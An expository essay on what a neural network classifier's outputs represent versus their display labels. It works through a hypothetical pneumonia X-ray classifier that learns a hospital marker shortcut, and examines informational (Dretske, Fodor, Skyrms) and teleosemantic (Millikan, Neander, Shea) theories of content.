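# What a Neural Network Classifier's Output Represents, and How That Differs from Its Label

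## What a classifier puts out and what the screen shows

A neural network classifier is a computer program that assigns an input, such as a photograph, a loan application or a chest X-ray, to one of a fixed set of categories. Engineers adjust the program on many examples whose categories are already recorded, rather than writing its sorting rules by hand. They stop when its results match the records well enough to be useful. Doctors, banks and judges who consult these programs see words such as "pneumonia", "high risk" or "malignant", but the program's output is a set of numbers. Those numbers need not represent what the words on the screen mean. Philosophers of mind and language disagree about whether the numbers represent anything and, if so, what determines what they represent.

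Cappelen and Dever (2021) introduce the problem in *Making AI Intelligible* through an invented bank customer, Lucie. A program called SmartCredit gives her a score of 550, and the bank refuses her a mortgage. When she asks what the 550 means, the bank readily answers that it represents how creditworthy she is. She then asks what makes it mean that. The bank shows her the network's wiring, its training history and the calculation of her score, but none of this settles the question for her.

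### From pixels to words

The classifier receives a digital X-ray as a grid of brightness values, which comes to 50,176 numbers at the common size of 224 by 224 pixels. These numbers pass through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds the products, applies a fixed mathematical function to the sum and passes the result to the next layer. SmartCredit, in Cappelen and Dever's story, has ten layers of 128 units, with about 150,000 weighted connections. Real image classifiers are larger. *Models and pre-trained weights*, part of the documentation for the PyTorch programming library, includes ResNet-50, which has 25.6 million adjustable numbers.

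The last layer yields one score for each category. The scores can be negative and have no upper limit, so most classifiers convert them with a function called softmax. If *z*ᵢ is the score in position *i*, the converted value is

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ)

where the sum runs over all positions. Every converted value lies between 0 and 1, and together they add up to 1. A thread on PyTorch's user forum, *Which labels correspond to pretrained model outputs?*, has a small example with three positions and the scores 2.3, 7.22 and −4.25. Softmax turns these into about 0.007, 0.993 and 0.00001. Position 1 (programmers count from 0) has the highest value, and the classifier's work is over.

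The numbers at this point are the classifier's output state, its final state for a given input before anyone attaches words to it. A separate table, the label map, pairs each position with a display label, the text the interface shows. In the forum example, the table pairs 0 with "cat", 1 with "dog" and 2 with "puma", so the software looks up position 1 and shows "dog". PyTorch's sample code works the same way. It prepares the image, runs the network, applies softmax and finds the position with the highest value. It then gets the name for that position from a list of categories and prints it beside the value as a percentage.

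Training does not use the words either. In a food-recognition example from Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*, the guide to another widely used library, a training photograph comes with the number 79, and a separate table maps 79 to "prime_rib". If the engineers supply no words, the software uses placeholders such as "LABEL_0", which a puzzled user reported finding in the saved table in the forum thread *How to set useful id2label and label2id in config.json using Trainer*. Engineers can add words afterwards with a few lines of text. In *Align label mapping with amazon_polarity dataset*, the contributor lewtun attached "negative" and "positive" to outputs 0 and 1 of a text classifier by editing its configuration file, the only file listed in the change.

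Cappelen and Dever imagine a skin-cancer program that prints "Malignancy chance = 73%" for a photograph of a mole. A programmer then rewrites the interface so that the same numerical result prints a verdict of second-degree murder. The network has not changed, so it would be odd to say that it had turned from a medical detector into a legal one.

The last step is the reader's interpretation. A doctor who sees "pneumonia: 80%" interprets it as information about the patient. Another program can take her place, for instance one that moves every X-ray scoring above some threshold to the front of the queue.

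Training sets the weights. Each training example has an annotation, a number representing the category that a person or a record has assigned to it. The network processes the example, and a formula called the loss measures the mismatch between the output and the annotation. For classifiers the usual loss is −ln *p*, where *p* is the softmax value in the annotated position. The loss for the forum's example is about 0.007 if the annotation is 1 and about 5 if it is 0. The training program calculates how a small change to each weight would affect the loss, adjusts all the weights slightly to lower it, and moves on to the next examples, often millions of times. SmartCredit's annotations were scores that human assessors had given to past customers. The assessors thought in words, so words influenced the scores, but only the numbers entered the loss.

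### Content and the possibility of error

A state's content is what it represents, and a state with content can be true or false, accurate or inaccurate. Cappelen and Dever compare the sentence "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" with a sock that Alan Turing wore. The sentence is true if the tower is in Paris and false if it is not. The sock cannot be true or false, because it does not represent the world as being any particular way. A classifier's output state might have content, like the sentence, or have none, like the sock.

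Engineers' use of the word "representation" does not settle what a classifier's output represents. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, point out that machine-learning researchers use the word for any internal encoding of data that a model can use in some operation. Landau and Keren do not object to this usage. Philosophers, however, usually require a representation to do more than track some feature of the world.

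The extra demand comes largely from Grice's *Meaning* (1957). A shout of "Fire!" means fire even when there is none, but smoke over a forest means fire only if there is a fire, whatever a hiker concludes from it. Grice's own examples were measles and a bus bell. We can't consistently say that a patient's spots meant measles and that he did not have measles. But we can say that three rings on the bell mean the bus is full and add that "the conductor has made a mistake". Grice called the first kind of meaning natural and the second nonnatural. He traced nonnatural meaning to people's intentions. Roughly, someone means something by a sign if he intends it to produce a belief in an audience through the audience's recognition of that intention.

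A display label fits this account easily, because programmers choose the word "pneumonia" so that readers will take it in its English sense. Its content is what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* calls derived, like that of percent signs and stop signs, which mean what they do by collective arrangement. On the theories that the entry surveys, thoughts have their content without any such arrangement. It is harder to say whether an output state has content of its own or only derives it from the people around it, since a network doesn't obviously have the intentions Grice describes. His distinction between natural and non-natural meaning may also be less clean than he supposed. The essay *natural meaning for natural language* objects that instruments displaying their readings in words blur it, and a classifier's screen is one of these. The word appears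 there because of a physical process, as smoke does, but it also belongs to a language.

Scientists often use a weaker relation than natural meaning. A state carries information about a condition if the two are statistically dependent, so that the state changes the probability of the condition. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) treats this as the least restrictive idea of representation in use across neuroscience, computer science and philosophy. By this standard, a person's heart rate represents her excitement. According to the paper, however, statistical dependence does not capture misrepresentation, in which a state has a content that does not fit the case it is about. Someone who puts on prism glasses that flip the image will at first reach left for an object on the right, and it is natural to explain the error by saying that her visual system misrepresents where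 the object is. But her visual states depend on the scene as strongly as anyone else's, so they carry just as much information.

This is why philosophers test theories of content on error. A belief that today is sunny is true on sunny days and false on others, and a state that could not be false on any day would not be that belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) describes how error defeats a simple theory on which a state represents whatever always causes it. Joan usually forms the belief that a cat is present when there is a cat, but one evening a small fox causes it. Under the theory, the content of her belief must then be "a cat or a small fox is present", which is true. Any other mistake can be turned into a true belief in the same way, so the theory leaves no room for error. The philosopher Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction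 problem, after the "or", and Landau and Keren argue that it applies equally to the internal states of neural networks.

### A thousand X-rays

For example, engineers might train a classifier with two output positions on 1,000 chest X-rays, 500 from hospital A and 500 from hospital B. Hospital A treats sicker patients, and 400 of its 500 have pneumonia, compared with 100 of the 500 at hospital B. Staff at hospital A also place a small metal marker on the plate, which appears in a corner of every image. Hospital B doesn't use a marker. Each X-ray is correctly annotated 1 for pneumonia or 0 for its absence, and the label map pairs 1 with "pneumonia" and 0 with "no pneumonia".

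The network has learned to respond only to the marker. Its output is high, meaning that position 1 has the larger value, when the marker is in the image, and low otherwise. Later a third hospital, C, which uses no marker, buys the program. Half of C's patients have pneumonia.

| Hospital | X-rays | Patients with pneumonia | Marker | Output | Output agrees with disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500 | 400 | yes | high | 400 of 500 |
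| B | 500 | 100 | no | low | 400 of 500 |
| C | new patients | half | no | low | half |

The output matches whether the patient has the disease in 800 of the original 1,000 films. At hospital C it matches in half, which is no better than chance. The marker is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the annotation in the training data but isn't the property the annotation names. This example is simplified and extreme, because a real network would combine such a feature with many others, including some that relate to the lungs.

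The softmax values can look normal. A network that can only distinguish marked films from unmarked ones minimizes its average loss by putting 0.8 in position 1 for marked films and 0.2 for unmarked ones, because those are the actual proportions of pneumonia in the two groups. The screen at hospital A then shows "pneumonia: 80%" for every patient, and 80% of them do have it. At hospital C, it shows "no pneumonia: 80%" for every patient, whether or not they have pneumonia.

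In Grice's natural sense, a high output means that the marker is present, because the two always occur together. It does not naturally mean pneumonia, since 100 healthy patients at hospital A also got a high output. It still carries information about pneumonia. Among the 1,000 patients, the probability of disease is 50% before seeing the output, 80% after a high one and 20% after a low one. These facts don't determine what the output represents. With the same weights and films, the number of cases the network misrepresents depends on the interpretation. If a high output represents pneumonia and a low one its absence, the network misrepresents 200 of the 1,000 cases, namely the 100 healthy patients at hospital A and the 100 sick ones at hospital B. If the outputs represent the presence and absence of the marker, it misrepresents none of the 1,000 and makes no mistakes at hospital C either.

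### Three places where things go wrong

Some bad results simply come from wrong annotations. A clerk at hospital B may record pneumonia for a patient who had heart failure. The film then enters training marked 1 instead of 0, and the loss pushes the weights in the wrong direction. The remedy is to correct the record and train again.

A wrong display label arises after the network has computed its scores. If somebody edits the label map so that position 1 reads "no pneumonia" and position 0 reads "pneumonia", the weights and scores stay the same, but every screen shows the opposite of what the engineers intended. Correcting those two lines of text fixes the error. If the engineers had also annotated every healthy patient 1 and every sick one 0, the two errors would cancel out, and the doctors would see the same screens as if neither had been made.

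A reader can also misinterpret a correct output. Suppose the label map is correct, the patient has pneumonia, and the doctor takes "pneumonia: 80%" to mean that the disease has reached 80% of the lung, or that it is severe. Because the mistake is in her interpretation, retraining the classifier or changing the label map would not necessarily prevent it.

The 100 healthy patients at hospital A fit none of these descriptions. Their annotations were correct, the label map pairs positions with words as its makers intended, and the doctor reads "pneumonia" in its ordinary sense. The word on the screen is still false of these patients. Whether the output state behind the word is also false depends on what that state represents, if anything. Philosophers have given four main answers to that question.

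On the informational view, an output represents the condition for which it is reliable evidence. On the teleosemantic view, content depends on function, so an output represents what training selected it to track, even when it fails to track it. Externalists such as Cappelen and Dever hold that content depends on the history that connects an output to a property through the people who made the program and use it. Alfred, a fictional engineer in Cappelen and Dever's work who has no patience with philosophy, thinks the output is only a useful number and all the content comes from the people who write and read the words.

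## The informational view: an output means what it is evidence for

The informational view explains representation in terms of evidence, in the sense that smoke is evidence of fire. *Mental representation, naturalism, and teleosemantics* describes physical correlation as the most popular basis for explaining how a wholly physical system could represent the world beyond it. The American philosopher Fred Dretske gave the view its best-known form in *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981). He wanted an account of information that did not presuppose a mind to interpret it, which makes the view an obvious candidate for classifiers. If the view is right, the content of an output depends on the films, the weights and the hospitals rather than on what the engineers intended.

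### Dretske's strict condition

Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, sets out the definition on which the rest of the book depends. Let *r* be a signal, *s* the thing it concerns, *F* a property, and *k* whatever the receiver already knows about the possibilities. The signal carries the information that *s* is *F* when

*P*(*s* is *F* | *r*, *k*) = 1, while *P*(*s* is *F* | *k*) < 1

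A fuel gauge carries the information that there is petrol in the tank only if, given the reading, it is certain that there is some. The *k* stands for what the receiver already knows, because the same signal can carry more information for one receiver than for another. Suppose a chess player knows that her opponent's knight is on one of two squares. If she learns that it is not on the first, she also gets the information that it is on the second. A player who learns the same thing without that prior knowledge does not get this information.

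Dretske gives three reasons for requiring a probability of 1. Suppose the threshold were 0.8. A high output from the X-ray classifier would then carry the information that the patient has pneumonia, and if 80% of patients with high outputs were over sixty, it would carry that information too. But perhaps only 60% would both have pneumonia and be over sixty, so the output would not carry the information that both are true. A lower threshold would also break what Dretske calls the xerox principle: if C carries the information that B, and B carries the information that A, then C carries the information that A. Perhaps 80% of patients with high outputs have pneumonia and 80% of patients with pneumonia have a fever, but fewer than 80% of patients with high outputs have a fever. His third reason is that information should be able to give us knowledge. Someone who draws a ball unseen from a bag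 of 94 red balls and 6 white ones does not know that it is red, and Dretske asks why we should suppose that he has the information that it is.

The strict condition gives the same result for the X-ray classifier as Grice's natural meaning: a high output carries the information that the marker is present, but not that the patient has pneumonia. All the films with high outputs also came from hospital A, but a probability of 1 is not enough for Dretske, who requires the correlation to rest on a law rather than a coincidence. A thermometer in his room carries information about the temperature there but not in your room, even if both rooms are equally warm, because only a change in his room would have changed the reading. The network's weights tie the output to the marker in this way, but only a staff habit ties the marker to hospital A, so under the strict condition the output carries no information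 about the hospital. Scarantino (2015), in *Information as a Probabilistic Difference Maker*, points out that by 1988 Dretske had relaxed the requirement and accepted any condition that explains why a correlation persists. A hospital's routine is such a condition, so under the relaxed requirement the output also carries information about the hospital.

The probabilities also depend on which possibilities we count. If a coin left on the plate makes the same bright patch as the marker, a high output does not strictly guarantee a marker. Dretske replies that every measurement takes some things as fixed, which he calls channel conditions. People who read a voltmeter, for example, assume that its spring has not weakened. If stray coins are as far-fetched as a weakened spring, a high output carries the information that there is a marker. If they turn up every week, it carries only the information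 that there is a marker or a coin. Dretske concedes that deciding what to take as fixed is partly pragmatic, but he finds the same element in our ordinary notion of knowledge and does not count it as an objection.

Even with this allowance, many philosophers think he set the standard too high. Suppes, in *Probability and information*, calls the demand for probability 1 a mistake, though not one that ruins the general plan. Scarantino objects that real signals rarely make anything certain. A ringing doorbell does not guarantee a visitor, because children sometimes ring and run away. The difficulty is serious for medical classifiers, because a program that diagnosed pneumonia correctly in 99% of cases would never, under the strict condition, carry the information that a patient has it.

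### Information by degrees

The graded versions of the view start from the mathematical theory of communication that the engineer Claude Shannon published in 1948. Shannon measured uncertainty by a quantity called entropy:

*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

where the sum runs over the possibilities. The unit is the bit, and a fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. Mutual information is the average amount by which a signal reduces the entropy of something else. For the disease *D* and the output *R*,

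*I*(*D*; *R*) = *H*(*D*) − *H*(*D* | *R*)

Half of the 1,000 patients have pneumonia, so before we see the output, there is 1 bit of uncertainty about whether any one of them has it. After a high output, the probability of pneumonia is 80%, which leaves 0.72 bits of uncertainty. After a low output, the probability is 20%, which leaves the same amount. The output therefore carries about 0.28 bits of information about the disease. It leaves no uncertainty about the marker or the hospital, so it carries a full bit about each.

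| Property | Probability before the output | After a high output | After a low output | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 50% | 80% | 20% | 0.28 bits |
| Pneumonia or marker (or both) | 60% | 100% | 20% | 0.61 bits |
| Marker in the image | 50% | 100% | 0% | 1 bit |
| Film from hospital A | 50% | 100% | 0% | 1 bit |

The amount of information a message carries does not determine its content. Dretske remarks that we can average how much information two messages carry, but that there is no average of the news that his grandmother had a stroke and the news that his daughter is getting married. Likewise, the figure of 0.28 bits does not specify what a high output indicates, because it would be the same for a network whose high outputs went with healthy patients, and low outputs with sick ones, in 80% of cases.

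The philosopher Brian Skyrms keeps the direction of the change as well as its size. He identifies the informational content of a signal with a list, or vector, that has one entry for each possible state of the world. Each entry records how much the signal changes the probability of that state:

log₂ [ *P*(state | signal) / *P*(state) ]

A high output has the vector (+0.68, −1.32) in bits for pneumonia and its absence, and a low output has (−1.32, +0.68). For the marker and its absence, a high output has (+1, −∞), where −∞ means that the signal rules the state out. Skyrms treats propositional content, the kind that a sentence has, as the special case in which a signal rules out some states. By that standard, the high output has the propositional content that the marker is present, but it has none about pneumonia because it only shifts the odds.

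Scarantino uses the same ratio to measure how much one signal supports one state, and he warns against confusing a rise in probability with a high probability. Suppose a screening clinic runs the classifier on apparently healthy volunteers, and 4% of those with marked films have pneumonia, compared with 1% of an equal number with unmarked films. A high output raises the probability of pneumonia from 2.5% to 4%. The ratio is the same as before, so the entry for pneumonia is again +0.68 bits, although 96% of the people with high outputs don't have the disease. The mutual information between output and disease drops to less than a hundredth of a bit.

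So the amount of information depends on the population as well as the network. At hospital C, where no film has a marker, the output is always low, so it carries no information about pneumonia. It carries none about the marker either, since the marker's absence was already certain. If we add 500 patients from C to the original 1,000, the information about pneumonia falls from 0.28 bits to about 0.14, even though the network's weights are unchanged. Background knowledge also matters. A doctor at hospital A who knows that 80% of its X-ray patients have pneumonia learns nothing about her patient from the output, because it will be high whether or not he has pneumonia.

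### Properties that no display label names

The output in the example carries more information about the hospital than about the disease, although the screen refers only to the disease. It also carries some information about anything else that differs between the two hospitals' patients, such as their age or where they live. Dretske accepts this consequence and says that a signal has no single informational content. For example, a sound that carries the information that the doorbell is ringing also carries the information that someone is pressing the button, if the ringing guarantees it.

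Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from X-rays, CT scans and mammograms, a task that radiologists generally consider almost impossible. They measured success by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the network gives a higher score to a random member of a group than to a random non-member, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The AUC was 0.91 to 0.99 for X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 for chest CT and 0.81 for mammograms, and the networks still did well on images from hospitals that had not supplied the training data.

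Gichoya and colleagues then looked for a feature that explained this result but did not find one. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of 0.55, and diagnoses alone reached at most 0.61. A model that combined age, sex, disease and body build reached 0.65, while the networks working from chest X-rays exceeded 0.95. Clipping the brightest pixels, which removes the information about bone density, made little difference, and neither did blanking out any one ninth of the picture. A network could still predict race well after a filter had removed all recognisable anatomy. Networks trained on films from a single hospital or a single type of equipment could also still predict race.

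These networks were trained with race as the annotation, so they show only that the images contain information about race. A disease classifier might ignore it. Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2021) ran a more direct test in *Reading Race*, the study's preprint. They trained a network to detect diseases on chest X-rays, froze its weights and replaced its last layer with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a property from another network's internal states. The probe identified Black patients with an AUC of 0.86, White patients with 0.84 and Asian patients with 0.80, although race was not used to train the disease network.

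Sutariya and Petersen (2026), in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, repeated the freezing procedure and found a weaker effect, with an AUC of 0.64 on films from the training collection and 0.62 on films from another. They used only frontal views, kept one film per patient, randomly varied the training images and tested on equal numbers of patients with each disease from each racial group. Any of these choices may have lowered the AUC. Because the test films were balanced, differences in how common each disease was could have helped the probe only a little. Cropping the films to a box around the lungs lowered the AUC on the outside collection to 0.59 and hardly affected diagnosis, but it made no difference on films from the original collection.

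Sutariya and Petersen also stress that a network can encode race without using it to diagnose. They cite *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (Glocker and colleagues, 2023) and a later study by the same group. As Sutariya and Petersen summarize the results, disease networks encoded race about as strongly as a network trained only on everyday photographs, so training on disease had apparently added little. This is awkward for the informational view because it suggests that a network's states can carry information about a property merely because that property affects the pictures.

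A probe on the second-to-last layer also can't establish what information the output carries, since the last layer may discard what the probe finds. *When Annotation Patterns Are Learned* (2026) provides more direct evidence from dermatology. It compares a network's predictions across skin types for images of the same disease. The network never received skin type as an input, but the odds of its predicting erythema, a reddening of the skin, differed by a factor of about four between darker and lighter skin. In the human annotations, the factor was about six. This network's output for "erythema" therefore also carries information about skin type.

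Researchers disagree about where the information on race comes from. In *RadDiff*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a network to sort 15,000 chest X-rays by race. They then selected the White and Asian patients it classified most confidently and had a second AI system describe how the two sets of X-rays differed. The differences were mostly in devices and procedures, such as the position of a catheter tip, and in how often the lungs looked normal. Shen and colleagues conclude that non-biological factors largely drive the predictions. But the second system's top answer was correct in only 47% of cases on their own benchmark. It could also find only differences that can be put into words, whereas Gichoya and colleagues' filtered images had no visible anatomy left to describe.

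Heart scans support the idea that much of the information lies outside the organ of interest. *An investigation into the causes of race bias* reports very accurate predictions of race from magnetic resonance images of the heart, and the predictions stayed accurate after the researchers removed the heart from them. The networks responded most to fat under the skin and to image artefacts. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports weaker predictions from ultrasound videos of the heart. These predictions did not carry over well to another institution and seem to have come from known differences between the patient groups. Such disagreements matter a good deal for medicine but less for the informational view, on which a correlation that depends on catheters counts as much as one that depends on anatomy, provided that it is not a coincidence.

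### The disjunction problem

If a state represents everything it carries information about, it represents far too much and can never misrepresent. Under the strict condition, a high output carries the information that the patient has pneumonia or the film has a marker. This is true even of the 100 healthy patients at hospital A, because their films have the marker, so the output is not wrong about them. The same thing happened with Joan's cat and fox. Dretske knew that information in his sense is always true, and he held that false information is no more a kind of information than a decoy duck is a kind of duck.

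Relaxing the condition doesn't help much. If a probability of 0.8 is enough, pneumonia becomes one of the contents of the high output, and the 100 healthy patients become errors. But the marker, the hospital and "pneumonia or marker" also meet the lower threshold, and if the output represents any of these instead, the same 100 outputs are correct. *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content* (Buckner 2022) presents this as a dilemma for Dretske. If the theory requires perfect correlation, it can settle what a state represents but gives an implausible account of error, while allowing imperfect correlation makes room for error but leaves too many candidates for what the state represents. For example, a state that makes a bird snap at its food may correlate to different degrees with houseflies, flies in general, prey, and small dark moving specks.

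Skyrms's vectors have the same problem, according to *Propositional content in signalling systems*. A signal rules out only states that never occur with it, so it can never rule out the actual state. The paper proposes giving each signal the content it would have at the nearest separating equilibrium in the signalling system's evolution, which is a stable arrangement where each state of the world has its own signal. This fits the broader idea in Skyrms and Barrett's *Propositional Content in Signals* (2018) that such content emerges when signalling settles into a pattern. A classifier does not evolve, but we might treat training as its evolution. We would still have to specify the states of the world. If they are sickness and health, the nearest separating equilibrium pairs a high output with sickness, and the network misrepresents 200 of the 1,000 cases. It misrepresents none if the states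 are marked and unmarked films, because it has already reached the separating equilibrium for those states.

### Dretske's learning period

Dretske's own solution was to separate the time when a state acquires its content from the time when it can go wrong. Teachers show a child birds and other animals and correct her answers until something in her head responds consistently to the information that a thing is a bird. If she later sees an aeroplane and says "bird", her belief is false because she has used a state that developed to carry information about birds. Dretske also describes how to test what a learner has picked up. Every sample of water contains oxygen atoms, so a child who learns "water" also gets information about oxygen. We can show that she has not acquired the concept of oxygen by testing her on rust or air, which contain oxygen but are not water.

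The equivalent test for the classifier needs films that show either the disease or the marker, but not both. A healthy patient's film with a marker gets a high output and a sick patient's film without one gets a low output, so the network learned to respond to the marker. The correlations during training support the same conclusion, since every high output occurred with the marker but only 80% occurred with pneumonia. On this theory, the outputs for the 100 healthy patients are accurate, and so are all the outputs at hospital C. The theory still allows one kind of mistake. If a coin on the plate later produces a high output, the network has misrepresented the coin as a marker.

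Fodor doubted that even this kind of mistake survives. A coin on one of the training films would also have produced a high output, so the information available in training was arguably about markers or coins from the start. He also saw no principled way to say when learning stops. Buckner develops this objection by noting that people go on improving their skills for decades. He adds that learners constantly make mistakes during training, when the theory requires a perfect correlation. The objection about when learning stops is weaker for a classifier, because engineers usually freeze the weights before they sell the program. The objection about mistakes during training applies in full, because a network starts with more or less arbitrary weights, and a useful one may still get a tenth of its training examples wrong at the end. Dretske later gave more weight to what a state was recruited to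 do, which brought him close to teleosemantics.

### Fodor's asymmetric dependence

Fodor's alternative doesn't require a learning period. Horses cause people to think "horse", and cows do too on dark nights. According to Fodor, cows would stop causing the thought if horses stopped causing it, but horses would still cause it if cows stopped. The thought is about horses because the other causal connections depend on the connection with horses, and not the other way round.

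We can try this on the X-ray classifier by breaking each connection in turn. If the technicians cover the corner of every film, the marker no longer produces a high output, and neither does pneumonia, because sick patients got high outputs only through hospital A's markers. If the sicker patients start going to hospital B, pneumonia no longer goes with a high output, but the marker still produces one. The connection with pneumonia depends on the connection with the marker, so once again the output represents the marker.

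One could reply that the dependence ran the other way during training. The network learned to respond to the marker only because marked films were often annotated as pneumonia. Fodor rules out this reply by considering only how the connections depend on each other now, regardless of how they arose. Without that restriction, his test would give no clear answer here.

A more serious difficulty is that the marker affects the output only through a bright patch in the corner of the image. If bright patches stopped producing high outputs, so would markers and coins. By the same reasoning, the output represents the patch. Fodor's answer, in the case of horses, was that they look different from every angle and in every light, so no single visual pattern can replace the animal as what is represented. That answer might also work for a real network that combines thousands of lung patterns, but it doesn't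 work for our network, because its patch is always the same.

### The strongest correlate

Another group of theorists accepts imperfect correlations and holds that a state represents whatever it correlates with best. The philosopher Robert Rupert proposed in 1999 that a mental term for a natural kind, such as a species or a chemical substance, refers to the kind whose members are most efficient at causing it. In 2001 the psychologist Marius Usher proposed something similar in terms of mutual information. Eliasmith (2000), in *How Neurons Mean*, notes that a state has too many causes to represent them all. A dog causes someone's "dog" state, but so do the photons that reach her retina and, more remotely, the dog's ancestors. He proposes that the state represents the cause on which it statistically depends most strongly across all the stimuli it may receive.

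Proposals of this kind allow for error, because the best correlation need not be perfect. A state could correlate with cats more strongly than with anything else and still sometimes occur in response to a fox. These proposals also weaken the disjunction problem. In the table above, "pneumonia or marker" scores 0.61 bits, more than pneumonia alone but less than the marker alone, so adding a condition with "or" does not always raise the score.

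In the X-ray example, the output is more closely tied to the marker than to pneumonia on each measure. Marked films produce a high output in 500 cases out of 500, and films of patients with pneumonia in 400 out of 500. The output's mutual information is 1 bit with the marker and 0.28 with pneumonia. Adding hospital C's 500 films, in line with Eliasmith's wider range of stimuli, changes these figures to about 0.92 and 0.14. Only Rupert's restriction to natural kinds might change the result, since a hospital's metal marker is hardly a natural kind and pneumonia may be one. But the output would then represent pneumonia only because the restriction excluded the marker, which the output would still track more closely.

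A supporter of the informational view can accept that the output represents the marker. The output is then right about every film, and the mistake at hospital A is the word "pneumonia" on the screen. This position is coherent, and it directs attention to what the network responds to. It also implies that when engineers say the network got 200 films wrong, they are describing a mismatch between the output and its display label, not a false output.

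The position is harder to defend for a classifier that works well. Suppose engineers retrain the network on films without markers, and it now responds to the cloudy patches that pneumonia causes in the lungs. Some sick patients have no visible patches, and some patches have other causes. Because the disease affects the output only through the image, the output must correlate at least as well with some pattern of pixels as with the disease. The strongest-correlate theory therefore implies that even this network represents cloudy patches on a film, not pneumonia, unless its supporters have an independent reason to rule out such patterns as candidates.

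## The teleosemantic view: an output means what it was trained to track

On teleosemantic theories, what a state represents depends on its function as well as on what it correlates with. A stopped heart still has the function of pumping blood, so it has failed in a way that a stone, which doesn't pump blood either, has not. Similarly, a state can have the function of occurring when a patient has pneumonia and still occur when he is healthy. On these theories, a state represents what it has the function of matching, and it misrepresents when it fails to match.

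Most of these theorists use "function" in a historical sense that doesn't require a designer. On the philosopher Karen Neander's definition, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an organ's function is whatever earlier organs of its type did that helped the animal's ancestors to reproduce and so led natural selection to favour the genes that produce such organs. A heart's thumping noise is not one of its functions, because the noise did not help anyone's ancestors to reproduce. A damaged pineal gland that cannot secrete melatonin still has the function of secreting it, because its predecessors did. Theories of content need functions that don't depend on anyone's intentions. An intention already has content, so a theory that relied on intentions would explain content by appealing to content.

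Joan's belief about the cat can now be false. It can have the function of occurring when a cat is present, and a fox that sets it off one evening does not change that function.

### Five accounts of how function fixes content

Dretske's later theory, from *Explaining Behavior* (1988), keeps his notion of information and adds learning by reward. Suppose a rat gets food when it presses a lever while a light is on. Some state in its brain already indicates that the light is on, and because of this, the rewards connect that state to the pressing movement. From then on, the state has the function of indicating that the light is on, and so that is what it represents. Buckner explains the theory in terms of two kinds of cause. The state triggers each press, while its past relation to the light is the structuring cause, which explains why the state came to control the pressing. If a reflection later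 sets off the state, the rat presses the lever and the state misrepresents the reflection as the light.

Dretske recognized that it can be hard to determine what such a function is. Certain bacteria on the ocean floor need water with little oxygen, and they carry tiny magnets that steer them down into the low-oxygen sediment. If someone holds a bar magnet near them, they swim upwards and die. The magnets are in error if their function is to indicate low oxygen, but not if it is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, which they have indicated correctly. Dretske proposed in 1986 that a state determinately represents the distant condition only in a creature that can keep learning new ways to detect it, because there is then no fixed list of nearer conditions for the state to represent instead. Philosophers dispute whether this works. The proposal would not show that the output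 of a classifier with frozen weights represents a distant condition, because such a classifier learns no new ways to detect anything.

Ruth Millikan's theory explains a representation's content by how the representation is used. In her view, every representation passes from a producer to a consumer, and natural selection or learning has shaped the two to work together. For example, a beaver that senses danger slaps the water with its tail, and other beavers dive for cover. The slap means that there is danger at that place and time, because that is what it had to correspond to on the past occasions when diving helped beavers survive. Many slaps may be false alarms, because the theory doesn't require danger to be certain or even likely when a beaver slaps. It only requires that slaps matched danger often enough for diving to benefit beavers overall.

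The frog is the standard test case. When something small, dark and moving comes near, the frog's visual system produces a signal and its tongue shoots out. The tongue mechanism exists because it fed earlier frogs, and it could feed them only when the signal corresponded to food. So for Millikan the signal means that there is frog food here now, although the frog's eyes cannot detect nutritional value. The philosopher Paul Pietroski thinks this kind of result goes too far. He imagines creatures called kimu that come to see red and enjoy it, so they climb a hill every morning to look at the sunrise. The climb happens to keep them away from predators called snorf, which hunt in the valley, and natural selection favours the trait for that reason alone. On Millikan's theory the kimu's state represents the absence of snorf, though a kimu might not recognise a snorf standing in front of it. Millikan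 accepts this and replies that a state need not represent what causes it.

Neander instead starts from the system that produces a sensory state, and holds that the state represents whatever that system has the function of responding to. The frog's visual system cannot respond to nutritional value, so natural selection cannot have favoured it for doing so, and its signal means only that something small, dark and moving is there. A frog that snaps at a small, dark, moving pellet has therefore made no perceptual mistake, but a frog with brain damage that snaps at an experimenter's hand has.

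Her full definition also deals with causes that lie too close to the animal. A state R represents a condition C if

1. selection favoured the system for producing R in response to C, and
2. where selection also favoured responding to something nearer, such as the light that C reflects, it did so because this was a means of responding to C, and not the other way round.

Unlike the strongest-correlate theory, the second condition explains how a state can represent an object even when it correlates better with the pattern of light the object reflects. The state represents the object because responding to the light was only a means of responding to the object. A classifier could likewise represent a disease if training favoured responding to pixels as a means of responding to the disease. Neander proposed her theory only for perception, and critics doubt that the second condition fits well with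 the rest of it.

Nicholas Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, combines several sources of function. He begins with tasks. A system has the function of producing some outcome if it meets two requirements:

1. It produces the outcome robustly, in response to a range of inputs and under a range of conditions.
2. Some process has stabilized the outcome, or a designer intended it.

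He recognises three stabilizing processes: natural selection, learning from feedback, and the outcome's contribution to an organism's survival. These can conflict. A rat that learns to press a lever for electrical stimulation of its brain's reward centres acquires a new function that does not help it survive.

Content then comes from the explanation of how the system performs its task. Rupert (2021), in a commentary also titled *Representation in Cognitive Science*, illustrates this with people who learn to sort images into two groups. Units inside these people come to respond to particular images and form two clusters, which produce the answers "A" and "B". The people sorted the images successfully in training, and were rewarded for it, because the units correlated with the images, so the units represent those images. Shea also allows content to rest on similarity of structure, as with a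 map, and does not look for a single formula that covers every case.

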